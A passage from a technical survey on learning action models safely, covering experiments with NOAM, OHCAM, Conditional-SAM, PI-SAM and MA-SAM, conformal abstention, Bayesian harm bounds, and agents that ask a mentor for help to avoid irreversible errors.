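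If the planners behave the same way, the test results for the separate models limit how well the same order, with the safe model first, would work after learning. In Driverlog, the agent would solve every problem, because the optimistic model would solve those the safe one couldn't. In Pogo, the agent would need the optimistic model for only 19 percent of the problems, so at most 19 percent of its plans would fail, compared with 76 percent for the optimistic model alone. In Satellite, the agent would solve between 71 and 95 percent of the problems, with at most 2 percent of plans failing. The disadvantage is that in Driverlog the planners would use up their time limit on nearly half the problems before trying the second model.

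Mordoch and colleagues also tested versions of NOAM with parts removed. The figures below are the percentages of problems each version solved during training, including those it solved while exploring.

| Domain | Safe model, random exploration | Optimistic model, informative exploration | Both models, random exploration | Full NOAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 16 | 91 | 93 | 94 |
| Depots | 59 | 93 | 93 | 94 |
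| Driverlog | 50 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Farmland | 92 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Pogo | 3 | 58 | 24 | 75 |
| Rovers | 43 | 66 | 67 | 56 |
| Sailing | 0 | 34 | 30 | 67 |
| Satellite | 3 | 44 | 28 | 40 |
| Sword | 78 | 98 | 89 | 99 |

The full NOAM system did best in seven of the nine domains, and the version with only the safe model did worst in all nine. In Pogo, that version solved 3 percent of the training problems, while the safe model from the full system solved 81 percent of the test problems. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that much of the safe model's success came from the experience that the less cautious parts of the system collected.

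In Rovers and Satellite, the optimistic model alone, with informative exploration, outperformed the full system. Mordoch and colleagues traced this to problems that either model could solve. A plan from the optimistic model may fail, but executing it can show that an uncertain action works, which a plan from the safe model never does. Trying the safe model first therefore protects the agent on the current problem but can leave it less capable on later ones.

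For comparison, they trained PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on the two Minecraft tasks. It solved 61 percent of the Sword problems and 1 percent of the Pogo problems. Both of NOAM's models did better on both tasks.

### Dropping the guarantee

Jewett and colleagues' method, OHCAM, gives up the safety guarantee and seeks out informative actions. Some of these may turn out to be impossible, so its attempts can fail while it learns. In the experiments, it planned up to four steps ahead to reach states where an informative action was available, with five seconds to choose each action.

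In August 2026, researchers compared OHCAM with Conditional-SAM and other learners on the six domains from Conditional-SAM's original tests. Each learner had data from 100 actions, and the ten test tasks in each domain were harder than the training tasks. The figures give the average percentage of tasks solved over five trials, alongside Conditional-SAM's original results.

| Domain | OHCAM, 100 actions | Conditional-SAM, 100 actions | Conditional-SAM, original tests |
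|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Maintenance | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Briefcase | 100 | 60 | 16 |
| Miconic | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| CityCar | 70 | 10 | 25 |
| Nurikabe | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Across the six domains, OHCAM solved 94 percent of the tasks and Conditional-SAM 58 percent. OHCAM did worst in CityCar, where one effect occurs only if the agent destroys a road while a car is on it, and few interactions reveal this effect.

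OHCAM chose its own actions, while Conditional-SAM learned from expert plans, made with the true model, in which 20 percent of the actions were random. Jewett and colleagues also gave Conditional-SAM the types of object an effect could reach and set its limit on antecedents to three, the most that any of the domains needs. These settings helped it in some ways, but expert plans tend to repeat the same successful routes and contain fewer informative actions. The other learners solved more problems with OHCAM's data than with random data, so part of OHCAM's advantage comes from how it explores.

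Conditional-SAM's results in Briefcase are puzzling. It solved 16 percent of the problems in the original tests after learning from about 6,100 actions, but 60 percent here after learning from only 100. The 60 percent has a standard deviation of 49 points, which would fit a learner that solved every task in three of five trials and none in the other two. The two teams also used different problems and planner settings, which can determine whether a planner succeeds with a model that is hard to plan with. Stern, Lamanna and colleagues note in *Evaluating Planning Model Learning Algorithms* that the field had no standard metrics or benchmarks for comparing learned models.

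Jewett and colleagues report that in CityCar, Conditional-SAM's model correctly predicted none of the changes, and 0.1 percent of the uses of actions it permitted were wrong. A safe model can't have either fault, so the data or the software must have violated the algorithm's assumptions. The 10 percent success rate in CityCar may therefore not be due to caution alone.

OHCAM's own models permitted no impossible actions and predicted only correct changes in the evaluation data for all six domains. A learner without a guarantee can thus end up with a model that behaves safely. But Jewett and colleagues could check this only because they had the true models; an agent with only its own records can't tell whether its best guess is right.

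The difference between the methods grew when observations were noisy. Jewett and colleagues randomly corrupted up to 40 percent of the facts in each observation and raised the budget to 250 actions. OHCAM's success rate declined gradually, while the other learners' rates fell sharply. OHCAM lowers the probability of a hypothesis when an observation contradicts it, whereas Conditional-SAM discards the hypothesis.

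They then tried the methods on a robot arm with a camera. About 5 percent of the arm's actions went wrong during data collection. In one setup the arm stacked blocks, some of which were magnetic and stuck together. In the other it wiped a plate, and a wet sponge left water behind. OHCAM collected 250 actions in each setup, which took 45 to 75 minutes. Its models solved all ten block tasks and all five cleaning tasks, while a hand-written model without conditional effects solved 20 percent of the block tasks and 40 percent of the cleaning tasks.

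Conditional-SAM's model allowed no plan for any of the block tasks. The noise violated its assumption that records are accurate, and the magnetic blocks violated its assumption that effects have no alternative causes. The test therefore shows how a safe learner performs when its assumptions fail, and doesn't measure how much the guarantee restricts planning when it applies.

A person supervised the arm throughout these experiments. Some actions could have irreversible effects, and placing one block on another with a magnetic block in between put excessive torque on the joints. Letting OHCAM try uncertain actions was acceptable because the supervisor could stop the robot.

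### The price of a failed plan

All these experiments score a failed plan the same as no plan. A rover that stays where it is and one that drives into a ditch each count as one unsolved problem. In NOAM's domains, an impossible action leaves the state unchanged. The simulated tests also check each whole plan without letting the agent replan. The scores therefore understate how useful an optimistic model is when failures are harmless, because the agent could learn from a failed step and try again, but overstate it when failures do damage.

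The benchmarks are also small. None has more than ten kinds of action, and each describes the world with a fixed list of facts and quantities chosen in advance. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about agents in less orderly settings. They are more useful for comparing two models of the same domain.

To include the damage in that comparison, let a solved problem be worth 1, an unsolved one 0, and a failed plan −c. If the safe model solves a share S of the problems, its average value is S, since its plans don't fail. An optimistic model that solves a share O and fails on a share F has an average value of O − cF. The safe model is better when

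c > (O − S)/F.

In Satellite, this gives (0.71 − 0.24)/0.02 = 23.5. The optimistic model is the better choice unless one failed plan does as much harm as 23.5 solved problems do good. The harm is probably much lower than that if the satellite misses a photograph and tries again later, but it could be far higher if the satellite damages its only camera. The threshold is a rough estimate because it depends on about two failed plans among 100 test problems. With one failure it would be 47, and with three it would be about 16.

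In Pogo, the safe model scores higher than the optimistic model whatever the penalty for a failed plan, even if there is none, because it solves more problems and avoids failures. The two would tie only if a failed plan earned three quarters of the credit for a solved problem.

In Driverlog, the optimistic model solved every problem, so by these figures it is the better model however large the penalty for a failure. But 100 successes don't prove that a model never fails. A model whose plans fail 3 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of no failures in 100 independent tests. If the optimistic model failed at that rate and solved the other 97 percent, the safe model would be better at any penalty above about 15.

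The same formula gives a threshold of 23 in Depots. The safe model does better at any penalty above zero in Counters, Farmland, Sailing and Sword. The optimistic model does better at every penalty in Rovers, with the same reservation as in Driverlog.

Both of NOAM's models came from an agent that was free to fail, so failures during learning don't affect the comparison between them. Those failures do matter if the alternative is to learn an equally good safe model from other people's records. Suppose an agent will face 1,000 Satellite problems, and learning the optimistic model takes 100 failed attempts, each as harmful as a failed plan. The optimistic model solves 470 more problems, but it now causes 120 failures in total instead of 20. The safe model therefore becomes the better choice once a failure outweighs about 3.9 solved problems, rather than 23.5.

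## When observations are incomplete or the true model is missing

Faulty records and unexpected causes left Conditional-SAM unable to plan for the block-stacking robot arm. That kind of failure does no damage because the agent doesn't act. But a faulty record can also remove the true hypothesis from the version space, and the learner may then be certain of something false and act on it.

### One misread fact

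In the earlier drug example, the drug works for anyone with flu who starts treatment early. The first patient, an adult non-smoker with flu, started early, and the drug worked. The second, an adult smoker with flu, also started early, but suppose a clerk recorded the start as late. The elimination algorithm deletes every literal that is false of a successful case, so it deletes "early".

| Second record | Lower boundary | Hypotheses left | Answer for an adult with flu who starts late |
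|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (early) | Flu, early, adult | 8 | "I don't know" |
| Misread (late) | Flu, adult | 4 | "The drug works" |

After the misreading, all four remaining hypotheses predict success for the late starter, so the clinic gives the drug and it fails. The failure contradicts all four and leaves the version space empty, so the clinic discovers that something is wrong only after treating the patient. If the original notes had included a similar failure, the clinic would have found the error before treating anyone. More successes wouldn't have helped, because every real success also fits the hypothesis that only flu matters. The elimination algorithm and SAM ignore failures, so they would keep recommending the drug to late starters.

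Errors about effects are easier to detect. Under the rules Aineto and Scala use, a hypothesis about effects fits a record only if it includes every change and nothing that was false afterwards. If a sensor wrongly shows that driving put a package on the truck, and a later drive ends without a package on the truck, no hypothesis fits both records.

A larger set of records makes a dangerous deletion more likely. If clerks misread each fact with probability 0.1 percent, a learner given 500 successes has a 63 percent chance of wrongly deleting at least one of the drug's two requirements. Waiting for three contrary records before deleting a literal reduces this to about 3 percent, but the risk still rises as records accumulate. To control it, the learner has to weigh contrary evidence against the expected error rate, as OHCAM does, and give up absolute certainty.

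### When no hypothesis is right

Even with accurate records, the true function may be missing from the hypothesis class. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) extends KWIK to this case by allowing the class to represent the environment with some error.

Suppose the best hypothesis in a finite class H is never off by more than D, the learner is given D, and there is no noise. The enumeration algorithm can discard only hypotheses that miss an observation by more than D. It abstains when the remaining hypotheses' predictions span more than 2D, and otherwise predicts the midpoint of their range. After an abstention, the observed output is more than D away from the highest or lowest prediction, so at least one hypothesis is discarded. The limit of |H| − 1 abstentions therefore still holds, but a prediction can be off by as much as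 2D. If the designer sets D too low, the learner may discard the best hypothesis, with the same result as a misread record.

Szita and Szepesvári found that learning can be much slower in this setting, even for simple problems. For example, when learning a linear function without noise or approximation error, a learner with 1,000 input features abstains at most 1,000 times. But if outputs can deviate from a weighted sum of the features by up to D, and predictions must be within 2D of the output, an adversary can force more than 20,000 abstentions. This is because a 1,000-dimensional space has more than 20,000 directions so close to perpendicular that the cosine of the angle between any two is at most 0.2. A weighted sum can equal 5D in one of these directions and stay within D of zero in all the others. So even if every output so far has been zero, the output in the next direction could be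 zero or 5D, and no prediction is within 2D of both. With 2,000 features, there are more than 400 million such directions.

Szita and Szepesvári also prove that an efficient learner of this kind still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm. Other guarantees for imperfect classes have conditions too. The one in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) holds only if the misspecification, the amount by which the class falls short of the truth, is no larger than the learner's target accuracy. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that finds a near-optimal policy if some model has a low training error and the learner has a good distribution of situations to explore.

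With yes-or-no outputs, a hypothesis can't be slightly off, so the usual assumption is that the best hypothesis in the class is wrong at most l times. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that for some infinite classes with Littlestone dimension d, any learner that abstains only a finite number of times must make at least l + d mistakes. In all these settings, someone has to supply a limit on how wrong the class can be, and past observations can't prove that the limit holds for new cases.

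### Hidden facts

Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, study trajectories in which the values of some fluents are missing. They assume that the visible values are correct and that actions have no conditional effects.

Their first algorithm, PI-SAM, applies SAM's rules to a fluent only when the record shows its value both before and after the action. Suppose a truck sets out with a cold engine, and the record doesn't show whether the engine is warm on arrival. The truck drove, so driving doesn't require a warm engine. But if the learner deleted that precondition, its model would allow cold starts even though the learner hasn't established whether driving warms the engine. PI-SAM therefore keeps the precondition until a record of a cold start also shows the engine's state on arrival.

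In general, no amount of data guarantees a useful safe model. If a fluent is hidden in every record, each action might require it to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. No state satisfies both possible requirements, so a safe learner can't permit any action.

Le and colleagues rule this out with an assumption called bounded concealment. Whenever an agent takes an action while some literal that it doesn't require is false, the record must show that fluent before and after with probability at least η. PI-SAM then needs at most

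(1/(εη)) × (2|A||F| ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

trajectories, which is SAM's bound divided by η. For twenty fluents, ten actions and ε = δ = 5 percent, SAM's bound was 8,849. If each value is independently visible 90 percent of the time, both are visible 81 percent of the time, and the bound rises to about 10,900. If each is visible 30 percent of the time, η is only 9 percent and the bound is about 98,000.

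Experiments on standard domains match this closely. The table shows how many transitions the learner needed to get all the preconditions right:

| Domain | All values visible | 30 percent visible | 10 percent visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 6 | 55 | 563 |
| Gripper | 5 | 51 | 476 |
| Ferry | 4 | 42 | 355 |
| Npuzzle | 1 | 9 | 92 |
| Hanoi | 1 | 10 | 95 |

Le and colleagues describe the 30 and 10 percent figures as the probability that a value is hidden, but the results make sense only if they are the probability that it is visible. PI-SAM often gave up little by being cautious, compared with FAMA, which has no safety guarantee. In the Transport domain with 30 percent of values visible, 23 percent of the transitions that FAMA's preconditions permitted were invalid. PI-SAM permitted no invalid transitions and slightly more of the valid ones than FAMA did.

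The second algorithm, EPI-SAM, also uses evidence that spans several actions. Suppose a truck with a cold engine drives to a shop, the driver unloads it, and the engine is warm at the end, but the record omits its temperature in between. Either driving or unloading warms the engine, so driving and then unloading is certain to leave it warm, even though neither action's effect is certain on its own. EPI-SAM keeps such alternatives and passes them to a conformant planner, which looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal under every remaining possibility.

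Le and colleagues prove that no safe algorithm can solve a problem that EPI-SAM can't, but ordinary planners can't use EPI-SAM's output. They tested a simplified version that produces an ordinary action model and lacks the safety guarantee, so their experiments don't show how well conformant planners handle the full version's output.

### Chance outcomes

If an action's result depends on chance, a plan can fail even when the model is exactly right. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, therefore use a different guarantee. Their algorithm, SAM+, learns an interval for each unknown probability, and with high probability all the intervals contain the true values.

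They prove that planning with this model is almost as likely to reach the goal as the policies that produced the records, or more likely. The number of trajectories needed and the computing time grow only polynomially. The guarantee is relative to those policies, so if the doctors in a clinic's notes cured 60 percent of patients, the guaranteed cure rate is not much below 60 percent.

Uncertainty about each step adds up over a long plan. Suppose a treatment has ten independent steps, each of which succeeded 95 percent of the time in the records. With 1,199 observations of each step, there is a 95 percent probability that every true success rate is within 5 percentage points of the observed one. At the observed rates, the whole treatment succeeds 60 percent of the time. A planner that assumes the lowest rate in that range for every step, 90 percent, calculates a success rate of only 35 percent.

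### Several agents acting at once

When several agents act at the same moment, even a complete and accurate record may not show which one caused a change. In one example, an online shop customer buys an item while another browses it, and afterwards the item counts as browsed. Either action, or both, could have caused this.

*Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, 2026) extends SAM to such records. Its algorithm, MA-SAM, stores the alternatives and narrows them down. If a later record shows that the item still doesn't count as browsed after a purchase, browsing must be the cause. MA-SAM leaves an action out of its model if any of the action's effects remains unclear. It assumes that the records show who did what and that agents acting together don't interfere with one another.

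With k agents, N_A actions per agent, N_F fluents and at most κ agents acting at once, the number of trajectories that any safe learner needs in the worst case is at least

(1/(32ε)) × (N_F × N_A^κ × C(k, κ) + ln(1/δ)),

where C(k, κ) is the number of ways to choose κ agents. The proof resembles the earlier one about drugs and missing symptoms. Each problem requires a particular group of actions to make one missing fact true. In any record of a different group, some other action could have been the cause, so the learner has to see each group separately with each missing fact.

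For ten agents with five actions each, 100 fluents and ε = 10 percent, the formula gives about 1,600 trajectories if one agent acts at a time, 35,000 if two act at once, and 470,000 if three do. With a single agent, the bound grows at the same rate as SAM's upper bound, so Mordoch and colleagues also prove that no safe learner can improve on SAM by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

MA-SAM can do much worse than the bound. If two actions always occur together in the records, it can't separate their effects and omits both actions, however much data it has. A second version, MA-SAM+, learns the pair as one combined action that agents can take together. The running time of MA-SAM+ can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

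Mordoch and colleagues tested both versions on seven benchmark domains and one based on the cooking game Overcooked. The baseline, SAM, had to ignore every record in which more than one agent acted, and it solved none of the test problems in Blocks, Satellite and Sokoban, where the new algorithms solved many. In Depots, after ten records, MA-SAM solved none of the problems and MA-SAM+ solved 73 percent. Both stayed below 40 percent in Rovers, even though MA-SAM's model permitted about 85 percent of the action uses that work. In a separate test, success generally fell as the number of rovers rose, and no algorithm solved any problem with 16 rovers.

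Most of the simultaneous actions in these tests were artificial. In 76 to 98 percent of the steps in the original plans, only one agent acted, so the researchers added dummy actions that switch an extra fact on or off. The results are therefore better evidence that the algorithms can tell real actions from irrelevant ones than that they can learn from close teamwork.

With the dummy actions, MA-SAM's success rate in Blocks fell to zero when the number of records reached 50. MA-SAM had permitted stacking only when the dummy fact was already true. A new record then included stacking at the same time as an action that made the fact true, so MA-SAM deleted the precondition, could not determine which action had made the fact true, and dropped stacking from the model. It could safely have kept stacking for states where the fact is already true, because the outcome there is the same whichever action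 made it true. PI-SAM avoids this kind of loss by keeping a precondition until it can also determine the effect.

If agents can interfere with one another, a safe learner may have to see every combination of actions before permitting it. It may need to see fewer if someone knows in advance the maximum number of actions a conflict can involve. For example, if conflicts never involve more than two actions, and every pair among three actions has worked, then all three can be taken together.

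### Accepting a stated error rate

When records are noisy or the model class lacks the true model, a learner can aim to keep its error rate below a stated limit. *Online Learning with Abstention* bounds a related quantity, regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Conformal abstention answers only when a confidence score is above a threshold, set so that at most a chosen share of its answers are wrong.

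Most methods of this kind assume that cases come from a fixed distribution and that the learner sees the correct answers. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) assumes neither. In its setting, a language model answers questions that an adversary may choose, and users give each answer only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

The paper's algorithm, ExAUL, learns more from this feedback by inferring what would have happened at other thresholds. If the model answers and the user gives a thumbs-down, every threshold below the confidence score would have led to the same wrong answer. If the model abstains, every threshold above the score would also have led it to abstain. ExAUL updates all these thresholds at once. With 100 thresholds, this lowers the regret bound by a factor of ten compared with updating only the threshold it used.

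The guarantee is that, over T questions, the number of wrong answers beyond the permitted share α is at most of order √T. For example, suppose α is 10 percent, there are 100 thresholds, the system answers half the questions, and the unstated constant in the regret bound is 1. Over 10,000 questions, the excess is then at most about 270, so up to 15 percent of answers could be wrong. Over a million questions, the limit falls to 10.5 percent. But if the system answers only 1,000 of the million, the permitted excess is larger than the number of answers, so the guarantee would hold even if every answer were wrong.

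Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL with GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.1 on question answering and dialogue, including under shifting and adversarial conditions. ExAUL controlled the error rate while answering a reasonable share of questions.

The guarantee holds only on average, like a limit on expected harm, so the errors can all fall on the same kind of case, such as patients with the rare blood type. The method also learns from bad outcomes, so it suits settings where a wrong answer does limited harm.

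### Bounding the probability of harm

Another approach is to estimate each action's risk before taking it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues derive upper limits on the probability that an action causes harm, which an AI system could use to reject dangerous actions. The learner gives each hypothesis a weight and adjusts the weights as data arrive. Bengio and colleagues then look for a hypothesis that is both plausible and pessimistic. Averaging the predicted harm over all hypotheses isn't cautious enough, because the true one may have a low weight.

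To do this, the learner needs a lower bound on the true hypothesis's weight. If the data come from that hypothesis, the reciprocal of its weight doesn't rise on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, its weight therefore never drops below δ times its starting value, even if the cases aren't independent. The learner can keep every hypothesis whose weight is at least δ times its starting value and use the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts.

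In the example of the misread drug record, suppose all 82 hypotheses start with equal weights, all kinds of patient are equally common, and 1 percent of recorded facts are wrong. After the two records, the true explanation has a weight of about 0.24 percent. For δ = 5 percent, the floor is 0.05/82, or about 0.06 percent, so the learner still considers that explanation. If a failed treatment counts as harm, the learner withholds the drug from the late starter, whereas the elimination algorithm was certain that the drug would work.

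The agent becomes more cautious as more hypotheses stay plausible, because keeping another hypothesis can raise the highest predicted harm but never lower it. Suppose one hypothesis has a weight of 0.01 percent and predicts that a drug will certainly kill the patient. With 100 equally weighted hypotheses at the start and δ = 5 percent, the weight floor is 0.05 percent, so the agent ignores that hypothesis. With 10,000 hypotheses, the floor is 0.0005 percent, so the agent takes it into account and refuses to give the drug. Lowering δ also lowers the floor. If outcomes are deterministic and records are accurate, the rule comes to require, as δ approaches zero, that every hypothesis in the version space predicts no harm.

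The true hypothesis must still have a positive starting weight, so the method offers no protection if the truth is missing from the class. The hypotheses must also describe how errors enter the records, and calculating the weights exactly is impractical for large classes. Even when the limit is correct, risk accumulates over many actions. An agent that accepts a 1 percent chance of harm per action could cause harm about ten times in 1,000 actions.

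### Whether inaction is certain

Doing nothing may also have uncertain effects, even though a cautious agent treats it as the safe option. If a clinic withholds a drug because the patient might react badly, the untreated flu might turn into pneumonia. A rule that permits only choices with known outcomes would then forbid both treating and waiting, but the clinic has to do one or the other. The usual theories avoid this problem by assuming that the result of doing nothing is known. In classical planning, nothing changes unless an agent acts, and Liaw and Plaut's agent always receives a reward of zero when it abstains.

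The truck's learned model shows how waiting can go wrong. It allows driving only with a warm engine. If the agent waits, the engine cools and the agent can no longer take the only action it was certain about.

One response is to treat waiting, or some other trusted default, as an action and learn its effects from records. A hospital, for example, may know far more about untreated flu than about a new drug. If the records establish what happens without intervention, the planner can include waiting in its plans and account for changes such as an engine cooling or an illness worsening. A human taking over can also serve as the default.

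This works only if the records of the default cover the situations in which the agent abstains, which tend to be unusual. A clinic with no notes on treated patients with the rare blood type may have none on untreated patients with it either. A default can also stop working when an agent relies on it too often. A doctor who can take over five cases a day may not manage fifty, so records from quiet days don't establish how well the default works on busy ones.

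Modelling the default also doesn't help if the agent's variables omit something important. The truck's four fluents record whether a package is aboard but not whether its contents are spoiling. If the package contains fresh milk and the truck waits at the depot for a week with its engine off, the model may correctly predict all four fluents at the end of the week even though the milk has gone bad.

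If no option is certain, the agent can compare risks instead. Suppose the upper limit on the probability of serious harm is 3 percent for treating a patient and 10 percent for waiting. A rule that rejects every action above 1 percent would block the treatment and leave the patient waiting, which has the higher limit. Choosing the lower limit would favour treatment, but the true risk of waiting could still be lower, because the 10 percent may only reflect how little the clinic knows about untreated patients.

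## Learning by asking for help where errors cannot be undone

The truck's learner has seen two drives, both with a warm engine, and 16 models of the drive still fit its records. Suppose the agent makes a thousand more deliveries, always with a warm engine, as its safe model requires. All 16 models correctly predict the result of every drive, so they all still fit the records, and the agent still refuses to drive with a cold engine.

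Any agent that acts only when every hypothesis in its version space agrees will stop learning in this way, provided that effects don't depend on chance, records are complete and accurate, and the true hypothesis is in the class. An agent that explores would get the missing evidence by trying a cold start, but that isn't an option if a single failure could wreck the truck or kill a patient.

### Where new evidence can come from

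Recorded demonstrations can answer questions that an agent could hardly answer alone. A combination lock with twenty switches has 1,048,576 settings. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011) point out in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* that a teacher can reveal the right setting in one demonstration, while an agent might have to try them all. But demonstrators usually don't know what the agent is unsure about, so they may all warm the engine first.

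A supervisor can answer questions about the agent's current situation, so each answer is more useful than a typical record. But every answer takes someone's time, and the supervisor must either already know the answer or take the risk of finding out.

Sometimes the agent can still distinguish between hypotheses using actions it is permitted to take. A plan's final result can be certain even though an intermediate state is uncertain. In Le and colleagues' example, driving and then unloading is certain to leave the engine warm, but either step could be the one that warms it. An agent that carries out this plan and checks the temperature after driving learns which step it was. Similarly, a planner that required certainty only about facts that matter could give a patient a medicine without knowing whether it tastes bitter, and then ask the patient. This kind of learning adds no risk, but it can't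 settle whether the flu medicine causes a reaction in patients with the rare blood type, because that uncertainty is the reason for withholding it.

### How many refusals a supervisor has to correct

Suppose a supervisor watches an agent that uses SAM and steps in whenever it wrongly refuses an action. The action's precondition is a conjunction, and the world has |F| fluents, so SAM's list of possible preconditions starts with all 2|F| literals. The agent refuses only if some literal on the list is false in the current state. If the supervisor shows that the action works anyway, that literal can't be a precondition, and SAM deletes it. Each correction deletes at least one literal, so the agent can wrongly refuse the action at most 2|F| times.

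With twenty fluents, the limit is 40. SAM shortens its list the same way the elimination algorithm does, so the algorithm's mistake bound lowers the limit to 21, even if an adversary chooses the states. The agent stays safe throughout because each demonstration also shows the action's effects.

The limit on wrong refusals is much higher when actions have conditional effects. With twenty fluents and antecedents of up to two literals, each action has 40 possible preconditions, 40 possible effects and 801 candidate antecedents for each effect, or 32,040 in total. Every corrected refusal rules out a possible precondition or a candidate antecedent, or reveals a new effect, so an agent using Conditional-SAM could make up to 32,120 wrong refusals per action.

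These limits count only wrong refusals, and the agent can't tell which of its refusals are wrong. If it has to ask whenever it is unsure, it will also ask about cases where the action doesn't work, and those answers don't shorten SAM's list. For the lock with twenty switches, an agent that keeps asking whether the current setting will open it may need more than a million answers. The limit of 21 applies only if the supervisor notices the wrong refusals without being asked.

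### A teacher who steps in when the student expects too little

Walsh and colleagues found a way for the teacher to notice when the agent needs a demonstration. Their agent learns a task over many episodes, and before each one it reports to the teacher how much reward it predicts it will earn. If the prediction is much lower than what the teacher could earn, the agent must be underestimating some plan, and the teacher gives a demonstration. If the prediction is too high, the teacher lets the agent go ahead and earn less than it predicted.

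Suppose the teacher can earn 10 and the agent should come within 1 of that. In the simplest version of the rule, the teacher demonstrates if the agent expects to earn less than 9.5. An agent that expects 4 gets a demonstration, but one that expects 12 and will earn 3 doesn't, because it will discover its error by itself.

The agent combines two kinds of learner. For parts of the world it can learn efficiently alone, it uses a KWIK learner and explores wherever that learner abstains, as in KWIK-Rmax. For conjunctions, it uses a mistake-bound learner that assumes an action won't work until it sees the action work. An agent exploring alone would never correct that assumption, but a teacher can correct it with a demonstration. Walsh and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations grows only polynomially with the number of mistakes that make the agent underrate a plan.

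They tested this in a block-stacking task where the agent had to learn the actions' preconditions and how often each action succeeded. A pure KWIK agent always predicted a high reward, so it never got a demonstration and spent its time testing possible preconditions. A pure mistake-bound agent learned the preconditions from the first demonstration but needed more demonstrations to learn the success rates. The combined agent also learned the preconditions from one demonstration, then learned the success rates on its own. It received further demonstrations in only two of 30 trials.

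In a second task, the agent could hunt a monster or pick berries, and the teacher was an expert hunter who ignored the berries. The combined agent learned to hunt from the teacher and discovered the berries by exploring, so its final policy was better than the teacher's.

The method saves the teacher's time by letting the agent make mistakes. Walsh and colleagues justify this by assuming that demonstrations are far more burdensome than the agent's own steps. Where an error can be final, the opposite is true, and overconfident agents need the most help.

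### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that must avoid errors it can't undo. In each round, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's measurements, and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the product of its payoffs over all T rounds. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

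Multiplying the payoffs makes small risks important. An agent that is 99.9 percent safe in each round has only about a 0.005 percent chance of getting through 10,000 rounds. For a 95 percent chance, it must keep the risk per round to about one in 200,000. Learning theorists usually ask only that the average loss per round approach zero. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

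In general, no agent can both ask for help rarely and guarantee low regret. As the share of inputs on which it asks approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that in the worst case the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. This is true even if the inputs are random and the agent knows all of them in advance.

The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and two actions. In each section, one action is always safe, and which one varies independently from section to section. The wrong action is harmless at a section's edges, but in the middle it causes a catastrophe with probability 1 in 20,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds learns about at most a tenth of the sections. Elsewhere it can only guess, so it chooses wrongly in about 450,000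 rounds, each time with an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can transfer knowledge between similar situations, which they call local generalization. If the mentor took an action for input x′, taking it for a similar input x is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do for x. The difference in payoff is at most L times the distance between the inputs, for some constant L. The example with 10,000 sections also satisfies this assumption, so they need a second one, that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. Either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the adversary can't concentrate the inputs too heavily in one place.

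The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights. Before taking the action that policy chooses, it looks for a similar past input for which the mentor took the same action. If there isn't one close enough, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random times to keep improving the weights.

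This agent can act while plausible policies disagree, so it isn't certain in the version-space sense. It sometimes chooses differently from the mentor, but it makes few such mistakes, and each adds little risk because the mentor took the same action in a similar case. As T grows, the risk per mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes rises.

If inputs have n dimensions, total regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and the share of rounds with questions falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)). Both approach zero, but the share of rounds with questions falls slowly. In two dimensions, halving that share takes 1,024 times as many rounds.

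This result requires local generalization. Without it, any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even for some classes that are easy to learn when mistakes are harmless.

### When actions change what comes next

In that model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that must also earn rewards, in a world where some actions make certain states permanently unreachable and the agent can never start over.

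Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to "Heaven", where every later reward is high, and the other to "Hell", where every later reward is low. An agent with no other information can only guess. The standard guarantee for R-max would count an agent in Hell as successful, just as it would the vehicle at the bottom of the river. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and follows their own path. If the rewards are 1 and 0, an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1 over T steps. Limiting expected regret to 500 over 10,000 steps would therefore keep the chance of going to Hell to at most about 5 percent.

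The new algorithm works in much the same way as the old one. At each step, it does the following:

1. It proposes an action, using the weighted candidate policies.
2. It measures the distance from the current state to the nearest stored state in which the mentor took that action.
3. If the distance is more than ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
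4. With probability T^(−1/(2n+2)), it asks for the mentor's choice anyway and uses the answer to update the weights.

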